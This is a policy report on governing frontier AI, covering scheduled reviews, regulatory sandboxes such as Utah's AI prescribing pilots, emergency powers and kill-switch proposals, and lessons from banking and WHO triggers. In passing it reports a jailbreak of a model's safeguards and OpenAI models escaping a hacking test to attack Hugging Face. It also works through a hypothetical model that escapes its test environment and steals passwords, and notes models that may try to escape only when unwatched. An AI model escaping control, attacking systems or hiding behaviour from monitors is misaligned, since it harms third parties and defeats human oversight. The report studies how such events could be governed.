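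Their examples include the limits on fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years with help from an independent scientific committee. When the agency set its first limit for fine particles in 1997, the evidence on how they harm people was incomplete and industry disputed it. Congress paid for a large research programme, and an independent institute reanalysed the most important health studies and broadly confirmed them. The agency lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

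Even with this well-funded system, the agency repeatedly missed its five-year schedule, finishing reviews in 2006, 2012 and 2020. Air pollution also changes much less from year to year than AI does. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends reviews every three or six months, which would have to cover incidents, near misses and model updates. Between reviews, stricter controls would apply automatically if certain capabilities or patterns of misuse appeared. Nobody has tested the framework, and a regulator with a small staff could spend most of its time preparing the next review.

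The funding is probably the most useful part of the idea for AI. Capability tests that are hard enough to be useful are running out, and the companies that fund most of the new ones are also affected by the results. A law that set aside money for harder tests when it set its first thresholds would give reviewers better evidence about what models can do. Both camps want that evidence, so the funding would also be a "no regret" measure.

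### What sandboxes have achieved

A sandbox produces evidence by allowing something the law would normally prevent. A firm applies with a product, names the rule that blocks it, and proposes safeguards. If the regulator accepts, it waives or modifies the rule for that firm for a fixed period, usually with limits on the number or type of customers. The firm reports its results, and the regulator can stop the trial. At the end, the firm complies with the ordinary rule, withdraws the product, or persuades the authorities to change the rule.

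The UK's Financial Conduct Authority popularized regulatory sandboxes when it opened one for financial firms in 2016. It received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50. The best-known evaluation is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, which began as a 2020 Bank for International Settlements working paper. Firms entered the sandbox in groups at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had entered with similar firms that had not. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards and were about 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

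The staggered entry makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the regulator chose firms it considered promising, and researchers can't entirely rule out that investors would have chosen the same ones anyway. The study found signs that the sandbox helped firms by reassuring investors and reducing the cost of dealing with regulation, but it measured business success, not whether customers were safer. In later work, Ranchordás criticised sandboxes more generally for weak design, such as having no comparison group or clear standard of success, which makes it hard to know whether a result would hold for firms outside the trial.

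AI sandboxes are at an earlier stage. *Article 57* of the EU's AI Act required every member state to have at least one in operation by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other countries, but the Omnibus postponed this by a year. The European Commission has drafted common rules for setting up, running and supervising them. Spain started early and chose twelve high-risk systems for its first group in 2025. European sandboxes mostly offer guidance and relax the rules less than their name suggests. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes.

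In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to a newsletter from the law firm Hooper Lundy. A ten-year waiver would outlast several generations of AI, so it would be closer to an exemption than an experiment. A separate bill, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, would let banks and other financial firms test AI under compliance plans approved by their regulator. Several states, including Texas and Delaware, have already set up sandboxes.

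### Utah's prescribing pilot

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and gave it the power to make agreements that let a firm use AI despite a rule that might otherwise prevent it. The Utah Code calls these regulatory mitigation agreements. The agency that regulates the firm's profession must also sign them.

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults upload photos of their faces and answer questions about their health. The system can prescribe only approved topical treatments, and it must refer severe cases, pregnant patients and anyone under 18 elsewhere.

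Supervision becomes lighter in three stages, which ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

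The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds conditions beyond the number of patients. A pilot of this type may apply for lighter supervision only if physicians agreed with the AI in at least 95% of cases, across hundreds of cases, and the system never missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. The document also describes a somewhat different schedule, with two physicians approving each prescription in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second and monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions in the third. With monthly audits, a systematic error could continue for a month before it was found.

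The pilot's trigger loosens rules, which makes it more robust than the triggers in earlier sections. When Anthropic's tests for weapons advice gave ambiguous results, the company had to decide whether to impose a burden on itself. In Utah, an ambiguous result leaves the strict supervision in place, so the firm has a strong incentive to produce clearer evidence. The pilot also has a trigger that tightens the rules as a backstop. The firm must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, after which a physician must again approve every prescription.

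This design needs a strict rule to start from. In medicine, only licensed people may prescribe, but most countries have no equivalent rule for training or releasing a frontier model. A legislature that wanted a loosening trigger for frontier AI would first have to require every developer to get approval. People who favour resilience would object to that as early restriction, although the promise of lighter rules for developers with good evidence might make it easier to accept.

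The pilot also has its own sunset. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, and a company can have at most two extensions of a year each. The office can end an agreement at any time. When an agreement expires, the ordinary rule applies again. The office reports its findings to the legislature every year and may recommend a permanent change in the law.

In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic is testing AI that renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the programme immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Doctronic was still in the first phase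 about six months after the agreement began, which is some evidence that pilots do not move to the next phase automatically.

The state later tightened the terms. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after filling 250 prescriptions in total. Now it must fill 250 in each group of medicines before that group can move, so a rarely prescribed drug can't advance on the record of common ones. The office also removed two drugs from the list, and the board set up a working group that reviews new proposals. The board was right to press for closer involvement, and the state could reasonably continue the trial while a physician checked every case.

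A state can waive only its own rules. In *ASCO AI in Oncology*, the law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether an AI tool may prescribe at all. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs and bars it from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. The office may also struggle to keep up. In a slide presentation, the State of Utah asked advisers to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

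The main measure of success, the agreement rate, is also limited. It measures whether the AI prescribes what a physician would have prescribed, not whether patients get better. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. The company also reports outcomes to the state each month, but without a comparison group it will be hard to tell whether its patients do better or worse than they would have with ordinary care. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the state wants to find out whether such a business could be beneficial, given long waits and high prices. For that purpose, the fair comparison may be with patients who would have gone untreated.

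### Rare and catastrophic risks

A small trial provides little evidence about rare events. If reviewers see no serious harm in n independent cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. After 100 patients without serious harm, the rate could still be as high as 3%. After 600, the limit is 0.5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without serious harm.

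Lighter supervision makes rare errors harder to find. If one prescription in 1,000 is harmful and physicians check a tenth of all prescriptions, they will find, on average, one harmful prescription in every 10,000 the system issues. The other nine will be found only if a patient or pharmacist complains. That is tolerable for acne cream, because any harm it causes is mostly mild and patients can reverse it by stopping the treatment.

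More cases would not solve the problem for catastrophic risks. A sandbox works only if the regulator can stop the trial after the first serious failure, and with an engineered pandemic the first failure is the catastrophe. It would also endanger many people who never agreed to take part. The Utah office accepts this limit, and its stated rule is to be less willing to test a use as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo.

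Sandbox participants are also unrepresentative. They are willing firms and ordinary customers, while the danger from a model that can help build weapons comes from a few people who would hide what they were doing. A year without incidents among acne patients, or even approved biology laboratories, would be very weak evidence of what such people could do with the same model. To find that out, a regulator would need adversarial tests in which experts try to defeat the safeguards.

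A sandbox could still test the procedures that a rule for dangerous models would rely on. A regulator could embed evaluators in a few companies for six months and measure how long the companies take to report a staged incident, whether the evaluators get the access they were promised, and how much the arrangement costs. It could also test whether a developer could return to full human review within a day, as Utah requires of its pilots. The regulator would then have measurements, rather than guesses, of how quickly a response could begin, though it would still have no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

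## Who could stop an AI system in an emergency, and on what evidence?

Reviews and sandbox trials take months or years, which is too slow when somebody needs to stop a model within hours. For those cases, a legislature can create a contingent emergency power, which a named authority may use only after making a defined finding, for example that a model threatens many lives. The authority may then order something that ordinary law does not permit, such as a halt to a company's training run.

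Congress has not created an emergency power to stop AI systems, but export controls led to the shutdown of two models in June 2026. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and get it to find software flaws and show how to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models came back the next day.

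In Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. In a commentary, the legal research institute LawAI left open whether the decision was wise, but objected that officials had scrambled to use laws written for other purposes and had given the company no due process. This is probably the best argument for an emergency statute, because officials who are frightened enough by a model will improvise a way to stop it if the law doesn't provide one.

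### How the parts fit together

Aviation offers a familiar example. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. Three days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft with an emergency order. Its power had six parts, and a power over AI would need the same ones:

- The finding is what the authority must establish before it can act. The FAA had to find an emergency that called for immediate action.
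- The decision-maker was the head of the FAA, who did not need a court's permission.
- The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. The FAA relied on satellite data and wreckage suggesting that the two crashes had a similar cause, long before investigators had finished.
- The permitted orders included a ban on flights.
- The duration was open-ended. The order lasted 20 months, until the FAA had approved changes to the aircraft.
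- Review was available afterwards, in a federal appeals court.

The FAA acted quickly once it had the evidence, but by then 346 people had died and regulators in many other countries had grounded the aircraft.

The standard of proof can decide whether a judge orders an AI system stopped. Suppose experts see a 10% chance that a model will help someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 100. If the law requires a judge to find that an attack is more likely than not, the judge must refuse the order. If the law requires only a substantial chance, which Karnofsky suggested might mean anything above 10%, the same evidence could fall just short of the standard.

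### One law and four proposals

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may already ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

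The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2026. It is closer to ordinary supervision than to an emergency power. The Commission does not have to find that harm is imminent, but it would normally build its case from document requests and evaluations, which take time. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may be unable to stop a training run.

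The American texts are all proposals. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill, which The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model that posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a threat to the department. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model, which would presumably prevent a repeat of what happened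 in June.

On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations that would let state officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their own models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December.

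California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue orders to contain a "critical safety incident" or disclose information about one, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials could also stop a model's training. In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill, provided its drafters fix some technical problems. He adds that it would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. If the legislature passes the bill in 2027 by the ordinary procedure, it will take effect in January 2028.

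In Congress, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes what Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors promise due process and are still taking advice on the text. They would let states adopt stricter rules, whereas Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

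An earlier bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is more specific about who would act. The Department of Homeland Security would give the orders after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026).

| | Status | Finding | Who decides | Possible orders |
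|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Anthropic's draft | Draft bill, October 2026 | Imminent threat of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspend a model's release or use |
| AB 1 (California) | Bill, December 2026 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Contain the incident, disclose information, stop training |
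| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Stop a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, July 2026 | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Shut down or limit a model |

The sponsors' summaries of AB 1 and the SAFE AI Act give no standard of proof or time limit for an order. Drafters often add these details late, but they will matter as much as who makes the decision.

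Anthropic's draft has the strongest protection against a hasty official, because a judge has to agree first. This need not cause much delay, since a federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary without hearing the other side. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. The earlier steps are slower, because an evaluator may take three days to report and the department must then prepare a case. AB 1 would give developers 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk.

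The penalties may also be too small to force a company to obey. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $20 million for each day it ignored a shutdown order. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep 85% of its revenue. The government would probably need a court order as well.

### Defining an emergency

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the proposed kill switches, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. Their article appeared in Lawfare on 20 October, before the SAFE AI Act outline and AB 1.

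AB 1 names a decision-maker, but the scope of an order is harder to settle. "Stopping a model" could mean ending a training run, withdrawing one product or switching off every copy, including those that hospitals and banks have built into their own systems. In June the government tried to cut off foreign users and ended up cutting off Americans too.

California's recommendations, which refer to "an emergency", and the SAFE AI Act outline are the least clear about when to act. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned article on an industry website, points out that their standards require judgement rather than measurement, so an official would have to interpret them under pressure. A company could not know in advance which events would lead to an order, and a court reviewing a bad decision would have little to test it against.

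Supporters can reply that a precise list would miss dangers nobody has thought of, which was Krueger's worry about tests for known weapons. They can also leave the details to an agency, as the AI Kill Switch Act does by requiring the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define which companies, models and incidents the law covers. That is reasonable if the agency writes its rules before the first emergency.

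AB 1 builds on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year was serious enough for mandatory reporting. AB 1 would widen the definition to include them. Legislators in 2025 wrote a clear rule but did not anticipate the next year's incidents, so a sensible law would combine a list of specific events with a narrow general clause for unexpected ones.

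### When the threshold is too high

Critics of Anthropic's draft make nearly the opposite complaint, that the finding it requires is too demanding. Reporters noted that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are high, and that Anthropic would be subject to the law it had drafted. The draft requires only a threat of 50 deaths, so a judge could act before they occurred. The numbers also resemble those in SB 53, so Anthropic did not invent them for this purpose.

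The word "imminent" may be a greater obstacle than the numbers. In Karnofsky's example of a novice who spends six months making a biological weapon, the attack is not imminent for most of that time. By the time it is, the person may already have all the advice they need, so suspending the model would achieve little. The threshold suits a cyberattack in progress much better than the slow spread of dangerous knowledge.

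Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who called the draft's policies "sensible" and said the company had advocated them since June. A fuller defence is that an emergency order should need a strong justification because it bypasses normal procedure, which is one of Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks of an extraordinary intervention. The draft's evaluators would also examine laboratories before any emergency arose, but their work would protect the public only if someone could act on a worrying result that fell short of the emergency threshold.

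The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, raises the same difficulty. *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that companies would have to report a model's escape, but the emergency authority would apply only to a catastrophic risk, again starting at 50 deaths or serious injuries. The post supports the reports because they would press companies to prevent escapes. It also warns that a company could reduce the number of reports by training a model not to try to escape, or by unintentionally teaching it to try only when nobody is watching. Officials waiting for the reports to get worse might therefore see fewer of them while the danger grew.

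Graded orders would avoid some of this. Officials could demand information or order a pause of a few days on modest evidence, but would need stronger evidence for a long shutdown. AB 1 and the AI Kill Switch Act both allow orders milder than a shutdown, but neither sponsor's summary ties the severity of the order to the strength of the evidence.

### Carrying out the order

An official with full legal authority may still be unable to stop an AI system. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined cutting off the electricity, which people often think of as the last resort. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and lawfully.

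Investigators might not know where the system was running. Even if they did, on-site backup power could keep it running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Officials would also be unsure who had the authority to act. If companies refused to help, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route would be through the courts. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

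Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, compare proposals for AI kill switches to the systems that shut down refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. A refinery stays in one place, though, and its operators test the equipment regularly. AI companies would need similar practice. Bureau of AI recommends rehearsals that record who can disable a system, how long it takes and what else stops working. The results would also be useful to a regulator.

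A California proposal would require verified containment procedures, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would fine developers up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain a working switch. An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that compulsory shutdown controls would become a security weakness. It compares them to the Clipper chip, a US government plan of the 1990s to give officials a way into encrypted phone calls, and recommends compulsory adversarial testing, stronger security rules and clear liability instead. The comparison is fair if the government controls the switch, but less convincing if the developer does, because the developer can already turn off its own servers.

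Downloadable models are harder to stop because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people hold, so the Commission's power to demand a recall would have little effect. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* makes the broader point that a capability may already be "in the wild" when a government halts a deployment. Officials could still order cloud companies to stop running the model, which would prevent some large-scale uses but would not stop a determined group with its own hardware. Supporters therefore have good reason to want powers that cover training and internal use, when the developer still has the only copy.

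### Ending an emergency

The June controls lasted 18 days, which suggests that an emergency measure can end promptly. But the history of export controls also includes a worse precedent. After the Export Administration Act, the legal basis for US export controls, expired in 2001, presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. Under American law a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal is so easy that the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

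Legislators are also more likely to grant such powers when people are afraid. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll, taken after the summer's incidents, in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. This fear may make it hard to have the calm debate that a trigger is supposed to allow.

A court or a guarantee of due process would help restrain officials, as supporters argue, particularly an official with a political motive, but a judge can enforce only the limits that the law contains. A simple safeguard is to keep the power in law but make each order expire after, say, 14 days unless the authority proves its case again.

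If the developer must prove at each renewal that its model is safe, the order could continue indefinitely. If the government must instead show that the model is still dangerous, ambiguous test results could end the order too early. A workable compromise is to require the developer to fix the particular fault that led to the order. It would be much easier for Anthropic to show that one way around Fable 5's safeguards no longer worked than to show that the model was safe in general.

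### A hypothetical escape

Suppose a Californian company is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. The model escapes from the test environment, breaks into two software firms and copies their customers' passwords. Nobody is hurt, but the attack causes about $20 million in damage. The company ends the test after six hours, but it cannot tell whether the model left a working program on the firms' servers. It plans to resume training the next day, and its own staff estimate a 5% chance of a far worse incident within a month.

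Under Anthropic's draft, the event would have a qualifying cause, since it is both a cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, but the threat would be too small. The damage so far is 2% of the threshold, and a 5% chance within a month is hard to describe as imminent. An evaluator who agreed would have no emergency to report to the Commerce Department, and a judge would probably refuse to suspend the model. The result might change if investigators found that the passwords opened control systems at several hospitals, because more than 50 patients could then be in danger within hours.

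AB 1 would probably permit an order. The company would have to report the escape within 24 hours, and the Office of Emergency Services could act to contain it, for instance by keeping the model offline while investigators searched the servers. The office could also demand the test records. If the company proved that the model had left nothing behind, the state would have a weaker case for delaying training, because there would be no incident left to contain.

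If both texts became law, the company could still contest the Californian order. A court would have to decide whether the federal ban on suspensions by any other "department, agency or officer" also applied to state officials.

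## How have automatic triggers worked in banking and public health?

Emergency powers over AI are too new to have much of a record, but banking and public health have relied on triggers for decades. The most relevant examples are the US rules for intervening in weakening banks, the extra capital that regulators can demand during a credit boom, and the World Health Organization's emergency declarations. Only the US bank rules are close to automatic, and they usually took effect too late because they depend on a number that falls after a bank is already in trouble. The other two leave the decision to officials, who have often hesitated.

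| | Indicator | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt corrective action (US) | A bank's capital ratios | Growing restrictions, then closure | Mostly the law |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | Credit relative to the size of the economy | Banks must hold more capital | A national authority, with a formula as a guide |
| WHO emergency declaration | No number, only a legal definition | Temporary recommendations that do not bind countries | WHO's Director-General, on a committee's advice |

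### Closing weak banks early

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and repaid its debts. Losses reduce capital before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures deposits. In the 1980s, US regulators were slow to deal with failing savings institutions, so in 1991 Congress required regulators to take "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital falls. The table shows the trigger levels that applied during the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators have since raised some of them and added another ratio.

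| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of all assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8 | Under 4 | Under 4 | The bank must produce a plan to restore its capital |
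| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6 | Under 3 | Under 3 | Regulators can have managers dismissed |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | Tangible equity of 2 or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Risk-weighted assets count a risky loan more heavily than a safe bond. A bank must meet all three ratios to stay in either of the top two categories. A bank in the top category with capital equal to 5% of its assets would reach the closure level after losing a little over 3% of those assets.

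The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system after the crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covers 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without crossing that threshold.

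All 270 failures cost the fund money, although preventing such losses was the main purpose of the law. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the banks that failed without triggering the rules. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, the rules seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

The main problem was using capital as the indicator, because losses may take months to show up in a bank's capital after borrowers stop paying. In early 2007, the share of bad loans at banks that later failed was already twice as high as at similar healthy banks. Examiners had noticed many of the problems too. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than 80% had been on a regulator's watch list, typically for about 21 months. Regulators could have acted on this evidence but often waited until the final days,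 because the law did not require them to act until capital fell.

Prompt corrective action gave poor warning of bank failures, but GAO's figures may understate what it achieved. Officials told GAO that many banks held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and a study of failed banks leaves out any that survived for that reason. The rules also helped state regulators close banks despite pressure to wait, and the 90-day deadline made closures more orderly by giving buyers time to examine a bank's books.

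### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $22.5 billion. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), SVB's parent company had reported core capital of 12% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size. Signature's figure was 10%, and both banks were far above the trigger thresholds.

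SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at their original cost if it intends to keep them until they mature, so most of the loss did not reduce SVB's reported capital. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's internal watchdog, notes that by the third quarter of 2022 the unrecorded losses equalled 110% of the bank's capital. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion the next day, when the state closed the bank.

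Supervisors had criticised SVB's management of these risks since 2018. In late 2021 they discussed lowering its ratings, but put off the decision for six months to collect more evidence. They began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed. Signature's regulator took its first such action the day before that bank failed.

Stricter standards for large banks originally applied to those with at least $50 billion in assets, about SVB's size at the end of 2017. In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to banks with at least $100 billion. SVB therefore did not have to meet them until 2021, after it had doubled in size.

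GAO had already reviewed 72 cases in 1991 and found that capital usually fell after other problems had appeared. It recommended additional tripwires based on unsafe practices. Congress required standards for matters such as management and asset quality, but in 1994 it gave regulators a lot of freedom over when to enforce them. Just before the financial crisis, GAO (2007) again called capital a lagging indicator, and it repeated its advice in 2011 and 2024. According to GAO, Congress had still not acted by February 2026.

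Regulators have some good reasons for resisting a change to the trigger. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the insurance fund, pointed out that the next crisis may have different causes from the last. A more sensitive trigger would also catch healthy banks, which might then cut lending unnecessarily. But the current indicator has stayed in place for 35 years even though it is widely known to be late, which suggests that a legislature should not count on improving a weak AI trigger after passing it.

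### Saving capital in a boom

The countercyclical capital buffer, part of the Basel III international standards that followed the 2008 crisis, applies to a whole banking system. Banks have to build up extra capital while credit is growing too fast, and regulators release it when trouble comes so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation. A country divides all the debt of its households and non-financial companies by its annual economic output (GDP), and then subtracts the long-term trend of that ratio. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points. The guide suggests no buffer if the gap is below 2 and the maximum, 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, if it is above 10. In between,

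buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

If credit is 157% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 7 percentage points and the suggested buffer is about 1.6%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need about $1.6 billion more capital. Authorities normally announce an increase up to 12 months ahead, but a cut takes effect immediately.

The committee chose this indicator after comparing it with others, such as bank profits and property prices, in past crises. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends it as a robust single guide but accepts that many criticisms have merit. One weakness is that the ratio can rise simply because GDP falls. If credit stays at 150 while GDP drops from 100 to 95 in a recession, the ratio rises to almost 158%. If the trend has barely moved, the formula then calls for a buffer of more than 1.8%, just when banks should be using their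 reserves.

For this reason the committee tells authorities to use their judgement and explain it publicly, and they have done so very differently. Norway announced its first buffer in 2013 and had raised it to 2.5% by the end of 2019. The Bank of England raised the UK's buffer to 1% in 2018, even though credit there was well below its trend, which the pre-2008 boom had pushed up. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, Norway cut its buffer to 1% and the UK cut its buffer to zero within days of each other. The Bank of England estimated that the UK cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses.

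The United States has the same tool and had not used it by 2026. Credit was below trend there too, so the formula gave no reason to raise the buffer. But several officials thought conditions were good enough for banks to start building it. In March 2019 the Federal Reserve's board voted to keep the buffer at zero, with only Lael Brainard against (regreport.info, *Fed Board votes to keep countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) at 0%*, 2019). Randal Quarles, who was in charge of supervision, argued that American capital requirements were already high enough for normal fluctuations and that the buffer should be zero "most of the time" (ABA Banking Journal, 2019). The board voted for zero again in December 2020 (Federal Reserve, 2020). The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists a minimum, a buffer based on stress tests and a surcharge for the most important banks, but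 no countercyclical buffer.

Quarles had a reasonable argument, because a high permanent requirement protects banks without anyone having to recognise a boom. American banks also got through 2020 without a wave of failures, but this is weak evidence for either policy because the government gave borrowers so much support. The disadvantage was that the Federal Reserve had no countercyclical buffer to release when the pandemic began.

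Other countries have since moved partway towards his view. The Basel Committee (2024) reports that more of them now require a positive buffer even when risks are neither low nor high. The pandemic did not begin with a credit boom, so a buffer built up only during booms might not have been available when it started. In the terms of the AI debate, these countries have added a little hedging to a policy that used to rely on a signal.

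### Declaring a health emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General decides after consulting an expert committee, then issues non-binding recommendations to governments.

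| | First public warning | Declaration | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014, when WHO reported Guinea's outbreak | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019, when Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |

WHO's first notice on Ebola listed 49 cases. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control, and by the time WHO declared an emergency there were more than 1,700 cases. Internal documents that the Associated Press later obtained show that officials had discussed a declaration in early June. They worried that it would anger the affected governments, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. Critics had also accused WHO of overreacting to the 2009 swine flu, which turned out to be milder than many had feared. An independent panel that reviewed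 the Ebola response in 2015 criticised the delay and recommended an intermediate level of alert.

WHO acted faster on COVID-19, but its committee still split over whether to declare an emergency when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General waited. Over the next week, confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because China was testing more people. The committee complained that it could only say yes or no, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

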